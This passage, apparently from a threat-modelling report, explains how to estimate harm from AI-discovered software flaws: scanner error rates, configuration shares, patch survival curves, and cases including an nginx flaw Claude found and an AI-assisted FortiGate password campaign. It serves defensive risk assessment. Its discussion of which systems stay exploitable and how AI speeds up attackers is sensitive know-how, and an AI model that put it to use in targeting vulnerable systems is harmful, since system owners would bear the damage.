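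Nobody knows which endpoints were really vulnerable, so some of the errors may be Nuclei's. For a flaw in the print-management software PaperCut, Nuclei found no vulnerable endpoints, while Shodan found 51 and ONYPHE found three, which suggests that the Nuclei test didn't work. Nuclei can also miss a vulnerable endpoint if a firewall blocks the test request. The result for version labels is more reliable than the apparent undercount, because Huang and colleagues had validated all but one of the tests used for version labels. Most of the tests behind the apparent undercount had not been validated, but a validated test for the data-analysis tool Metabase found ten times as many vulnerable endpoints as Shodan.

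For two flaws that Shodan detects with both methods, no endpoint appeared in both sets of detections. Huang and colleagues also put weight on this result, which they interpret as Shodan contradicting its own version labels. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because if Shodan replaces the "unverified" label with a "verified" one whenever a test succeeds, the sets could never overlap, however accurate the labels were.

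The commercial services also disagree with one another. Shodan and ONYPHE both covered ten of the CVEs, and for eight of these they disagreed on more detections than they agreed on. LeakIX agreed with the other sources less than 2% of the time on average, mainly because it looks for other kinds of security problems and reports few CVEs.

Huang and colleagues tested Nuclei, Shodan and ONYPHE on 43 machines that they put online for a week, 19 of them known to be vulnerable and 24 known to be safe. Nuclei found 15 of the vulnerable machines and raised no false alarms. Shodan returned results for 34 machines, finding 12 of the 16 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagging 2 of the 18 safe ones. ONYPHE covered only nine machines, finding all four vulnerable ones and wrongly flagging one of the five safe ones.

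The small number of requests the services send helps to explain their errors. On one common web port, Nuclei sent 1,774 different requests, while ONYPHE sent 11 and Shodan 8. Sending many requests to each machine is impractical for a company that scans the whole internet.

### Where the errors come from

Suppliers often fix an old version of their software without changing its version number, a practice called backporting. The system is then safe but still looks vulnerable. Both of Shodan's false alarms in the controlled test were on machines whose version matched a vulnerable one, but one had the official patch and the other had safe settings. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) also notes that the lists of affected versions in public databases such as the NVD are often incomplete or wrong, which can make a count too high or too low.

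Internet-wide scans can overcount a product by misidentifying other systems as that product. Censys staff rechecked the industrial systems that rival search engines reported in August 2024. Shodan listed 216,000 systems running CODESYS, software for industrial controllers, but Censys found that only 2,600 were real. Shodan had searched one port for responses containing the words "operating" and "system", which hundreds of thousands of ordinary web services also send. Of the 299,000 fuel-tank gauges Shodan listed, 2,900 were real. The error rate varied widely by product, and for Modbus, a common industrial protocol, 22,600 of the 36,500 listed systems were real. Censys competes with Shodan and has an interest in these results, but its explanation of the CODESYS error is specific enough for others to check.

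Some of the systems that scans count are decoys, known as honeypots. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, looked for them among industrial control systems. SecurityWeek reports that they started with roughly 150,000 devices in Censys data, covering 17 protocols and 175 countries. They estimated that about one in five were decoys or otherwise anomalous, according to *Rouxii* (2026), a paper on how AI systems for security testing deal with honeypots. Scanners try to filter out decoys, but *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that the filters probably miss some decoys and remove some real systems. The share of decoys may be much lower for business software. Shodan labelled only one of 69,369 addresses in part of Huang and colleagues' sample as a honeypot, although it may have failed to recognise others.

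**Shared and changing addresses.** One address can serve hundreds of websites or be shared by a whole office network. Home and mobile networks also change devices' addresses from time to time, so a database that keeps old records counts the same device twice. When Censys staff checked which listed services were still online, 92% of Censys's own were, compared with 68% of Shodan's and 10% of those from ZoomEye, a Chinese search engine. ZoomEye advertised 3.5 billion services, of which about 346 million were current. In the study by Huang and colleagues, more than a quarter of the endpoints didn't respond in an average round, although Shodan had listed all of them within the previous few weeks.

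A few machines can inflate the totals. About 0.2% of the hosts in the Censys sample responded on more than 20 ports with nearly identical fake services. Across all ports, these fake services outnumber the real ones, so including them would more than double the count.

**IPv6**, the newer form of internet address, has far too many possible values for scanners to try them all. They instead look up addresses found through other sources, such as website names, and miss the rest. They probably miss fewer servers than this suggests because, according to Durumeric and colleagues at Censys, most services with an IPv6 address also have an IPv4 one.

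Some networks block traffic from known scanners. The ZMap review by Durumeric and colleagues reports that blocking hides under 5% of services even from Censys, the most heavily blocked example it gives, and attributes most of this loss to a handful of providers. Because of random packet loss, a scan that sends only one packet to each host misses about another 2.7% of web hosts. Scanning from two or three distant locations recovers more of these hosts than sending extra packets from one place. Blocking and packet loss are therefore minor problems compared with misidentification, unless the systems of interest are concentrated in a network that blocks scans.

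### Correcting a count for detector error

Shodan classified most machines correctly in the controlled test, but nearly all its version-based detections on the internet appear to be wrong. Both results can be true because wrong detections make up a larger share of the total when fewer systems are vulnerable. Almost half of the test machines were vulnerable. If only 1,000 of 100,000 systems were, a detector with Shodan's error rates from the test would correctly flag 750 of the vulnerable systems but also flag 11,000 of the 99,000 safe ones, so 94% of its detections would be wrong.

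If analysts know a detector's error rates, they can correct for this. *Sensitivity* is the share of vulnerable systems that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe systems that it leaves unflagged. The detector flags some vulnerable systems correctly and some safe ones by mistake, so

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

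**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 flags 20% of 100,000 hosts as vulnerable. The true share is (0.20 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. About 6,700 hosts are therefore vulnerable, although the scanner flagged 20,000. It correctly flagged about 6,000 of the vulnerable hosts and missed nearly 700. The other 14,000 detections were false alarms.

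The answer depends heavily on the specificity. Keeping the other numbers the same:

| Specificity | Estimated vulnerable hosts |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 6,700 |
| 0.90 | 12,500 |
| 0.95 | 17,600 |
| 1.00 | 22,200 |

Changing the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, by contrast, only raises the estimate from 6,700 to 7,700. If the specificity is below 0.80, the formula gives a negative number. A negative number means false alarms alone should have produced more detections than the scanner reported, so at least one input must be wrong.

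Correcting for false alarms and missed machines usually lowers counts based on version labels and raises those based on good test requests. The scanner Nuclei raised no false alarms in a controlled test but found only 79% of the vulnerable machines. At those rates, a count of 10,000 would imply about 12,700 vulnerable machines.

Error rates precise enough to use are hard to find. Shodan's specificity in the controlled test was 16 out of 18, or 89%, but with so few machines the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 99%. If Shodan flagged 20,000 of 100,000 hosts and its sensitivity were 75%, the number of vulnerable hosts could be anywhere from zero to about 25,000 across that interval. The test also combined ten different flaws, and error rates may differ greatly between flaws. Specificity will be much lower for a product whose supplier backports fixes than for one whose version number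 changes with every patch.

Where a safe test exists, it is better to retest a random sample of the flagged systems and another of the unflagged ones. In the example, about 30% of the flagged hosts and 0.8% of the unflagged ones would be vulnerable. Applying those rates to the 20,000 flagged and 80,000 unflagged hosts again gives roughly 6,700, without needing error rates from another study. The unflagged sample would have to be large, since fewer than one host in a hundred would test positive. Neither method corrects for systems that the scan never reached.

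### Narrowing a million exposed systems

In *Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices*, Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues (2024) scanned IPv4 addresses for eight device and industrial protocols over two weeks in December 2023. They found 1,019,887 exposed systems but judged only 675,896 of them, about two-thirds, to be vulnerable or misconfigured.

| Protocol | Typical use | Exposed | Vulnerable or misconfigured |
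|---|---|---|---|
| MQTT | Messages between devices | 491,794 | 424,961 |
| CoAP | Small devices and routers | 301,933 | 150,927 |
| XMPP | Messaging and internet phones | 186,949 | 62,092 |
| Modbus | Industrial control | 28,787 | 28,787 |
| BACnet | Building automation | 7,251 | 7,251 |
| OPC UA | Industrial control | 1,797 | 1,210 |
| RTPS | Real-time industrial systems | 708 | 708 |
| DNP3 | Remote industrial control | 668 | 668 |

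(The last column adds up to 676,604. The published total appears to leave out the 708 RTPS systems.)

The first three protocols account for 96% of the exposed systems. Many of these are home routers, office phones and general-purpose message servers. A threat model of attacks on industrial equipment should start from the other five protocols, which together account for about 39,200 systems.

The "vulnerable" column also covers much more than known software flaws. Yaben and colleagues count every Modbus system because the protocol has no built-in security, and they count XMPP systems for problems such as expired certificates. The MQTT figure consists of servers that accepted a connection without a password. That is poor practice, but none of these servers revealed more than internal status information, and reading more would probably have required a login.

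An exploit for a particular flaw works on far fewer systems than are exposed. Of the 28,787 Modbus systems, 6,108 responded with their manufacturer and model. Among those, Yaben and colleagues found 659 BMX P34 2020 controllers running software below the recommended version. Of the 7,251 BACnet systems, 2,020 ran the building-management program Niagara 4, and 439 of those had versions with known flaws. These figures rely on version labels, so they may include false alarms. They may also be too low, because the manufacturers and models of the other 22,679 Modbus systems are unknown. If outdated BMX controllers were equally common among them, there would be about 3,100 in all.

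Excluding all decoys would reduce the numbers further. Yaben and colleagues removed some, such as addresses that responded to all eight protocols, but their filters were simple. If one in five of the remaining industrial systems were a decoy, the count would fall from 39,200 to about 31,400.

The raw count also missed some systems, because the scan ran from a single location and tried only the standard ports. Eight months later, Censys confirmed 42,000 Modbus systems, 13,100 BACnet, 2,400 OPC UA and 1,200 DNP3, which is between a third and four fifths more than the scan found, depending on the protocol. Some of that increase may be real growth. The difference between the two counts changes the estimate by less than a factor of two, whereas counting only BMX controllers with outdated software, instead of every system that uses Modbus, changes it by a factor of 44.

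Yaben and colleagues also looked up the vulnerable systems' addresses in data from GreyNoise, a company that records which addresses scan or attack others. GreyNoise had reported 7,424 of them, or 1.1%, and tagged 1,244 as malicious. Some of these devices appeared to be infected with malware. These counts can't be used to estimate the number of successful attacks, because they omit compromised devices that don't scan or attack other systems, and a reported address may now belong to a different device.

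### Software that scans cannot see

Internet scans miss machines on internal networks and most desktop software. A browser makes outgoing connections but doesn't accept incoming ones, so scans can't count the computers running a vulnerable version of Firefox.

Libraries, the ready-made components that programmers build into their products, are even harder to count. The banner normally names the product, not the hundreds of components inside it. A video website that processes uploads with FFmpeg may show no outward sign of using it, even if anyone can upload a malicious file.

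Scanners can sometimes detect a component indirectly, but the count then depends on how good the detection method is. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) describes a flaw with a CVSS score of 10.0 in a component that many web applications use. According to Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability*, Shadowserver improved its scanning method and then found vulnerable code at more than 165,000 addresses and 644,000 domains on 8 December 2025. The news site concluded that earlier estimates had been much too low. The two totals differ because many websites can share an address, and a scanner can find each one only by requesting it by name. Whether N should be 165,000 or 644,000 depends on whether an attacker who breaks into one site also gains control of the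 others at the same address.

Many AI-discovered flaws are in browsers, libraries and the Linux kernel, which limits what internet-wide scans can contribute to estimates of their harm. For these flaws, an analyst needs other data, such as a vendor's statistics on installed versions or a company's inventory of the components in its products.

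## Configuration and reachability

A count of exposed systems running an affected version usually overstates how many an attacker can exploit, even if the count is accurate. Large programs have many optional features, and a flaw in one feature endangers only the installations that use it. The harm formula accounts for this with c, the share of exposed systems in a vulnerable configuration. This share is close to 100% when every installation runs the faulty code, but for other flaws it may be far below 1%.

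### Breaking c into conditions

For a flaw that outsiders can use over the internet, c depends on four conditions:

1. The installed copy includes the affected feature. Whoever compiles a program, turning its source code into something a machine can run, can often leave parts out.
2. The owner has switched the feature on, with any other settings that the flaw needs.
3. An attacker can reach the feature without logging in.
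4. No other protection blocks the attack, such as a firewall that filters out suspicious requests.

An analyst can estimate a share for each condition and multiply them:

**c = c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄**

Each share has to be a fraction of only the systems that meet the earlier conditions. Suppose 80% of 100,000 exposed servers include a file-sharing feature, 5% of those have it switched on, 25% of those allow its use without a login, and 90% of those have no other protection that would stop the attack. Then c is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.009, and an attacker could exploit 900 servers.

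Published figures rarely fit this scheme because they usually describe a single setting across all systems. For example, 60% of all the servers might let visitors in without a login, since most serve public web pages. An analyst who used 60% for the third share would get 2,160 exploitable servers instead of 900. This wrongly assumes that the two settings are independent, when people who share files are more likely than others to require a password.

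The estimate can also be too low, because an owner who neglects one setting often neglects others. For *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (2022), Karl, Musch and colleagues scanned the internet for administration tools that anyone could use without a password. They found 9,549 servers running Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a browser, and 313 of them (3.3%) had no password. Very old versions made up less than 5% of the servers but 80% of those without a password. Suppose a flaw existed only in the very old versions and could be exploited only on servers without a password. Multiplying 9,549 by 5% and 3.3% would predict about 16 vulnerable servers, but the true number would be about 250.

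No standard correction would fix this. For Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, the servers without a password were spread fairly evenly across versions, so simple multiplication would have worked well. But across all the products in the study, servers without a password tended to run older releases. The unpatched share, u, may therefore be higher among systems with risky settings than among systems in general.

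When only separate figures are available, an analyst can still set limits. If a share p of systems meets one condition and a share r meets another, the share that meets both lies between

max(0, p + r − 1) and min(p, r).

For the Jupyter servers, this gives a range from 0 to 3.3%, or from 0 to 313 servers. The upper limit is often more useful. Regardless of how the conditions are related, c can't be larger than the share of systems that meet the rarest one, so one good measurement of a rare setting can rule out the highest estimates.

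### A severe flaw in a popular web server

CVE-2026-27654 is a flaw that Claude found in nginx, one of the most widely used web servers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27654 Detail*, an attacker could use it to crash a process that handles web requests, or to make the server copy or move files outside the folder it should stay in. The process's limited privileges restrict what the attacker can change.

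The flaw is in nginx's WebDAV module, which lets people manage files on a server over the web. It needs an unusual combination of settings, in which the owner has switched on the module's copy or move command in a part of the configuration that also uses "alias", a directive that connects a web address to a folder. A server that only delivers web pages does not need those commands.

None of this lowers the severity score. F5, which maintains nginx, gave the flaw 8.8 out of 10 under CVSS version 4 and recorded that an attack needs no login and no special conditions on the target. That description fits a server that already has the risky settings. Anthropic also lists the flaw as high severity.

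In *Claude + Humans vs nginx*, Cherni and Duong (2026) describe working with Claude on the flaw. They call the exposed population small but don't give a number. There seems to be no public measurement of how many nginx servers combine these settings.

Cherni and Duong note that the WebDAV module is optional and that nginx leaves it out by default when someone compiles the program. But many people install a ready-made package instead, and Debian, a widely used version of Linux, includes WebDAV even in its lightest nginx package. An analyst who looked only at the default build would therefore set c₁ too low. On Debian servers, the settings keep the number of exploitable installations small.

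A random sample of real configurations would help estimate c, the share of servers with the risky combination. If none of n sampled servers had it, the 95% upper limit on c would be about 3/n. Finding none among 1,000 servers would put c below roughly 0.3%, which would still allow for up to 3,000 exploitable servers among a million exposed ones. Configuration files posted online would be easier to collect, but many are examples or tests, so they may not resemble the settings on live servers.

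### Flaws in shared libraries

Reachability also matters inside a program. A product can include a library with a serious flaw and never run the faulty code. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the product calls the vulnerable function with data the attacker can influence.

Two flaws in Anthropic's published records show how much the share of products affected by a library flaw can vary. Both are in libraries that programs use to secure their communications, and Anthropic lists both as critical. One is in an OpenSSL function that checks digitally signed messages. A vast number of products include OpenSSL, but many use it only to encrypt network connections and have little reason to call that function. The other flaw, in wolfSSL, lets an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. Checking certificates is one of the main reasons to use such a library, so this flaw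 probably affects a much larger share of the products that include wolfSSL. A count of the products containing each library would not show this difference.

Security teams can check whether a vulnerable function is reachable with a *call graph*, a map of which functions in a program can call which others. A tool starts from the points where the program receives outside data and looks for a path to the flaw. This is better than checking only whether the library is present, but the tool can report paths that never run because an earlier check always stops them. It may also miss a path if the program decides which function to call only while it is running.

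Even with a correct result for each product, the analyst needs to weight products by how many systems run them to get c. Suppose 1,000 products include a library, 100 of them call the vulnerable function, and 20 of those pass it data from outsiders. Then 2% of the products are exploitable, but if those 20 include a popular browser and account for 60% of installations, c is 60%.

Anthropic's total of valid findings includes some in code that isn't normally reachable. Anthropic doesn't count these separately, so outsiders can't work out what share of the valid findings an attacker could use.

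### Open systems without a software flaw

Attackers can also take over systems that have no software flaw. Karl and colleagues studied administration tools that let users run commands on a server. If the owner leaves such a tool open to the internet without a password, anyone can run commands. Installing updates doesn't help, because the tool is working as its developers intended.

The researchers examined 25 popular open-source applications and found that 18 could be left open in this way. Nine of the 18 were insecure by default, four had been insecure by default in older versions, and five became insecure only if the owner changed a setting or exposed a port.

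On 3 June 2021, the researchers scanned the whole IPv4 internet for the 18 applications in about 22 hours. They used harmless requests to check whether each one was open, and did not run any commands. They then put one open decoy of each application online for four weeks and recorded every attacker who ran commands on it. The table shows seven of the applications.

| Application | Exposed systems | Open without a password | Share open | Attacks on the decoy |
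|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress | 1,462,625 | 345 | 0.02% | 9 |
| Kubernetes | 706,235 | 495 | 0.07% | 0 |
| phpMyAdmin | 184,968 | 396 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Jupyter Notebook | 9,549 | 313 | 3.3% | 99 |
| Nomad | 1,231 | 729 | 59.2% | 0 |
| Hadoop | 923 | 556 | 60.2% | 1,921 |
| Docker | 893 | 657 | 73.6% | 132 |
| All 18 applications | 2,507,526 | 4,221 | 0.17% | 2,195 |

Almost none of these products has a rate close to the 0.17% average. Docker, Hadoop and Nomad, which manage programs or data across many machines, made up 0.12% of the exposed systems but 46% of the open ones. An analyst who applied the average to Docker would expect one or two open systems, but 657 were open. Docker's rate of 73.6% covers only systems whose management interface faces the internet. Most owners never expose that interface, so the rate for Docker installations in general is far lower.

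Default settings explain much of the variation. Except for website software, which is open only until someone finishes installing it, every product with a share of about 5% or more was insecure by default. Jupyter Notebook began to require a password in December 2016, but hundreds of open servers remained in 2021. Some owners had deliberately removed the password, and an online answer explaining how had over 80,000 views.

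Attackers broke into seven of the 18 decoys. They reached the Hadoop decoy in under an hour and the Docker decoy in about seven hours, and most of the break-ins that the researchers examined were attempts to mine cryptocurrency. Five attackers were responsible for about two thirds of the 2,195 attacks. The number of available targets did not predict well which products were attacked. Nomad had the most open systems of any product, yet nobody attacked its decoy. The study had only one Nomad decoy, so this doesn't prove that Nomad systems were safe. If attacks came at random at an average rate of three every four weeks, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four weeks.

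After four weeks, more than half of the 4,221 open systems were still online and open. Owners had taken 43% offline or put them behind a firewall, and about 3% were still online but no longer open. Karl and colleagues suspect that attackers closed some of that 3% by completing an unfinished installation and locking everyone else out.

The scan probably missed some open systems, because it covered only common ports and looked up IP addresses instead of website names. The figures are also five years old, and the products' defaults may have changed. But missing passwords are still easy to overlook, because they usually don't get a CVE, so EPSS doesn't score them and they can't enter CISA's KEV catalogue. One leading commercial security scanner recognised only five of the 18 open applications as vulnerable, and another recognised only three.

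### Break-ins through weak passwords

Karl and colleagues didn't look for weak or default passwords, partly because trying passwords on other people's systems would have been unethical. Criminals do try such passwords, and AI can help them do it on a large scale. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. FortiGate devices are Fortinet firewalls, and many also give employees remote access to their company's network.

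The attacker searched the internet for exposed management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on devices that didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the devices. Once inside, the attacker copied each device's settings, which contained more passwords and a description of the internal network. In several organisations, the attacker then stole the complete database of user credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

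The investigators learned much of this from the attacker's files, which were on a publicly accessible server. The files included attack plans written by AI, victims' settings and the source code of the attacker's tools. They also show that the attacker's attempts to exploit known software flaws mostly failed, because the owner had installed the patch, the necessary port was closed, or the flaw didn't apply to the victim's version of the operating system. In the harm formula, u and c were too low among the systems the attacker tried.

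AWS estimates that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. The number and variety of the tools make that plausible, but the account can't show how far the same attacker would have got with ready-made tools and no AI. It also omits the number of devices the attacker tried and failed to enter, so it can't be used to estimate a, the share of attempted targets that attackers compromise. There were fewer victims than devices, because some organisations owned several of the 600.

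A much larger set of Fortinet passwords came to light in June. CISA (2026) warned of leaked credentials for about 74,000 devices, in a campaign known as FortiBleed. UT Austin's *'FortiBleed' leak exposes credentials for nearly 74,000 firewalls* (2026) puts that at roughly half of all internet-facing Fortinet devices. SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign* reports over 86,000 working credentials, which is compatible with CISA's figure because one device can have several accounts. A working password gives an attacker an opportunity, but these figures don't show how many owners suffered a further attack or lost anything.

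Fortinet said the campaign did not exploit any new vulnerabilities, but old ones may have contributed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fortinet thinks the attackers guessed weak passwords and reused credentials from earlier incidents. SecurityWeek explains that those incidents involved three login-bypass flaws, which Fortinet had patched in December and January. An owner who installed the patches but kept the old passwords could still be at risk in June. An estimate that treats patched devices as safe would leave out this harm, even though it began with a software flaw.

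### Why discovery tests are not enough

Someone who judged risk only by a model's ability to find vulnerabilities would overestimate the danger from the nginx flaw and underestimate the danger from attacks like the FortiGate campaign.

Tests of discovery and exploit-building in effect set c to 1, so a model is not penalized for relying on rare settings. Cherni and Duong noticed that Claude, without guidance, pursued the most powerful attack on nginx and accepted whatever settings that attack needed. Its first exploit worked in their test setup but would almost never have worked on a real server. People made the flaw a practical danger by asking which requirements were rare and whether the attack could do without them.

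c depends on the exploit as well as the flaw, so a better exploit can raise it. The nginx work is a single case, and newer models may need less help. Evaluators could test this by recording every setting a model's exploit requires, then running the exploit against a default installation and a sample of real configurations. A model that learned to write exploits that don't need rare settings would become more dangerous even if it found no more flaws than before.

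The FortiGate attacker used AI to write tools, plan attacks and organise stolen data, but still couldn't compile custom exploits or fix failed ones. A model that failed every test of vulnerability discovery might have been just as useful. Amazon's safety threshold concerns finding and exploiting new, high-value vulnerabilities, so it probably wouldn't cover this campaign, which Amazon's own investigators described.

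A threat model therefore needs a separate estimate for attacks on weak configurations. The harm formula still applies if c is the share of exposed systems with the weak setting and u is 1, since no patch will fix a bad password. To measure uplift, evaluators could give people with limited skills a test network with exposed management pages and weak passwords, and compare how many devices they enter with and without a model. Both groups should have ordinary scanning and password-guessing tools, because attackers already have them. AISI's simulated networks don't test this initial entry, because the model starts inside them.

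## Patch rates and the exposure window

When a flaw has a patch, the number of victims depends on how many owners install it before attackers exploit the flaw. In the harm formula, u is the share of vulnerable systems still unpatched. Because u can fall from nearly 100% to 25% within a few months, an estimate of it needs a date to be useful.

### From discovery to an installed fix

A fix takes several steps to reach users. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the maintainer, who writes and releases the upstream patch. Companies that build the software into their products then release their own updates. Finally, the owners of affected systems install the updates.

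Suppose a firewall contains a library with a flaw. The library's maintainer publishes a fix on 1 March, and anyone can read the new code from that day. The firewall's supplier needs two weeks to test the fix, so owners can't patch their firewalls until 15 March, and u stays at 1 until then.

Each step therefore needs its own data. For example, maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 2 November, but that figure does not measure how many users had installed the fixes.

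### Survival curves

A survival curve shows the share of the originally vulnerable systems that remain unpatched as time passes. It usually falls quickly at first and then flattens, because some owners have forgotten the system exists or can no longer get updates for it. A simple formula describes this shape:

**u(t) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)**

Here t is the number of days since owners could first install the patch, and f is the share of systems that nobody will ever patch. The half-life, h, is the time owners take to patch half of the remaining systems that they will eventually patch. The patch rate, the share of systems with the patch installed, is 1 − u(t).

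Take 100,000 vulnerable hosts, a never-patched share of 10% and a half-life of 30 days.

- On day 5, u = 0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−5/30) = 0.902, so about 90,200 hosts remain vulnerable.
- On day 80, u = 0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−80/30) = 0.242, so about 24,200 remain.

If attackers compromise a tenth of the unpatched hosts, an attack on day 5 has about 9,020 victims and an attack on day 80 has about 2,420. An AI model that cut the time needed to write an exploit from 80 days to 5 would therefore multiply the number of victims by 3.7 without discovering any new flaws. Owners would struggle to offset this by patching faster, because the half-life would have to fall from 30 days to less than two.

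The effect of a faster exploit depends on how quickly owners patch. The table keeps f at 10% and changes only the half-life.

| Half-life | Unpatched on day 5 | Unpatched on day 80 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 64,900 | 10,000 | 6.5 |
| 30 days | 90,200 | 24,200 | 3.7 |
| 90 days | 96,600 | 58,600 | 1.6 |
| 232 days | 98,700 | 80,900 | 1.2 |

If owners take most of a year to patch, attackers lose few targets by being slow, so developing an exploit faster adds little harm. It adds much more when owners patch within a few weeks.

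These ratios assume a single wave of attacks. When attackers keep trying for as long as they find targets, as many do, the length of the *exposure window* matters. This is the period when an exploit exists and a system remains unpatched. With a 30-day half-life, the window averages 71 days per host over the first year if the exploit appears on day 5, and 35 days if it appears on day 80. The earlier exploit therefore doubles the exposure, whereas it nearly quadruples it in a single wave. The ratio is smaller mainly because the never-patched hosts stay exposed in both cases.

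### Measuring the curve

An analyst can estimate f and h by scanning the internet repeatedly for the same flaw. Three counts at equal intervals are enough in principle. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the shares still vulnerable, then

f = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

Counts of 100,000, 55,000 and 32,500 hosts, taken 30 days apart, give an f of 10%. The number of hosts above the 10,000-host floor falls from 90,000 to 45,000 in the first 30 days, so the half-life is 30 days. But the estimate of f is sensitive to small errors. If the last count were 34,500, it would rise to 17%. More scans over a longer period would give a more stable estimate.

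Real scan data also depart from the formula. Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch?*, collected 30 months of daily Shodan counts for flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. Shodan could detect only 200 to 250 of the roughly 1,380 flaws listed, and Kopriva left out those with fewer than 50 vulnerable addresses. For most of the rest, the count fell slowly and almost linearly, then began to level off. An exponential curve would drop steeply at first, but for older flaws the data begin after the first weeks of patching and would miss such a drop.

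Not all of the decline came from patching. The number of vulnerable Microsoft Exchange servers dropped sharply around the end of April 2023, which Kopriva attributes to owners retiring their servers after Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2013 that month. A retired server is as safe from attack as a patched one, so retirements don't invalidate an estimate of u, but f is better understood as the share that will stay vulnerable for the period of the estimate. Backported patches cause a more serious error because a scanner that reads version labels may count patched systems as vulnerable for years and so overestimate f.

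Records from security firms avoid some of these problems. The firms sell software that checks a customer's machines and logs when each flaw appears and disappears. The logs cover internal machines that internet scans can't reach, but they leave out machines that the customer has forgotten to include and organisations that don't buy the software.

The starting date matters with either method. A curve may start when the patch appears, when a company detects the flaw, or when CISA lists the flaw as exploited. Only the first matches t in the formula. An average over completed fixes has a separate problem because it omits every system not yet fixed.

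### Heartbleed

The best-known study of patch rates followed Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014 that let attackers read private data from the memory of servers running OpenSSL. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Li and colleagues, 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of the secure websites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. Two days after disclosure, 11% were still vulnerable, and almost two months after, 3% were.

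Dividing by the initial share puts these results on the same scale as u. Between 20% and 46% of the vulnerable sites remained unpatched after two days, and between 5% and 13% after two months. The half-life was about two days at most, far shorter than in the example above, but the remaining share was similar. Heartbleed received enormous publicity and these were popular sites with staff to maintain them, so an analyst shouldn't expect an ordinary flaw to follow the same curve. The researchers also notified the operators of some vulnerable systems, and patching was nearly 50% higher among them, which suggests that some owners didn't know their systems were vulnerable.

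### Patch rates in 2025 and 2026

The most widely quoted recent figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 these organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before (CyberScoop). The median time to a full fix was 43 days. The organisations partially fixed another 58% of the flaws and did not fix the remaining 16% (Blizine, 2026).

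Verizon appears to count a flaw as fully fixed only once an organisation has repaired every affected machine, so its data don't show that u is 74%. If an organisation has 20 affected machines and each has a 95% chance of having the patch, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 have it is 36%. Most machines can therefore be safe even when the rate of full fixes is low. A low rate still matters for harm, because one unpatched machine may be enough to let an attacker into the whole network.

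The change in the median is also hard to interpret. Verizon compares the 43 days with 32 days a year earlier. But according to ASIS International, the 32 days in the previous year's report was for *edge devices*, equipment such as firewalls and remote-access gateways that stands between a private network and the internet. Organisations had fully fixed 54% of the edge-device flaws in that report. Unless the median for all the catalogue's flaws was also 32 days, part of the apparent slowdown comes from comparing different equipment.

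Data on individual machines are more useful for estimating u itself. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* draws on over a billion records from more than 10,000 organisations and gives a survival curve for critical flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025. The last column below shows the earlier formula fitted to this curve, with a starting value of 85.2%, a floor of 11% and a half-life of 13 days.

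| Days since KEV listing | Still open | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| 7 | 63.0% | 62% |
| 21 | 33.1% | 35% |
| 90 | 11.9% | 12% |

The formula fits well, but a 13-day half-life is probably too short for most flaws. The curve starts when CISA announces that attackers are using the flaw, which gives owners a strong reason to hurry. An AI-built exploit might appear before any such warning. The curve also starts at 85.2% instead of 100% because some owners had patched before the announcement.

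*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports from Qualys's records that 35% of flaws were still open 28 days after listing. The share still open can't rise from 33% on day 21 to 35% on day 28, so the two figures must describe different sets of flaws. The 35% is up from 27% a year earlier and about the same as in 2023.

Abbasi reports that the number of flaws still open at day 28 grew from 31 million to 184 million in four years, counting each flaw on each machine separately. The total grew faster, from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, so the share still open fell from about 45% to 35%. Part of the growth comes from Qualys covering more organisations. The 184 million figure is useful evidence of how much work security teams face, but the sixfold rise doesn't show that u or the number of victims rose sixfold.

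Patch times differ enormously between products, and averages hide this. Among 52 well-known flaws that Qualys tracked individually, the median time to fix was 232 days for one in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs on network equipment, and 231 days for one that let attackers bypass the login on F5 devices. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a framework for building web applications, the median was about seven weeks, but a minority of fixes took so long that the average was 266 days, 5.4 times the median. An analyst who used 266 days as a half-life would greatly overstate u in the first months.

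These flaws aren't a random sample, because they attracted unusual attention and Qualys chose them for its complete records of their exploitation. Kopriva mentions a 2019 flaw in Citrix's remote-access products that owners fixed fairly quickly, leaving almost no vulnerable systems, but calls such cases exceptions.

For some web software, even a good month-long patching process is too slow. Cisco Talos (2026), Cisco's security research group, reports that attackers were widely exploiting two WordPress flaws barely three days after disclosure, and puts the standard corporate patch cycle at 30 to 90 days. Attackers also continue to use older flaws. Halfway through 2026, 46% of the exploited vulnerabilities it was tracking had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier. The share of systems that are never patched can therefore matter as much as the patching half-life.

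### Whose systems the samples cover

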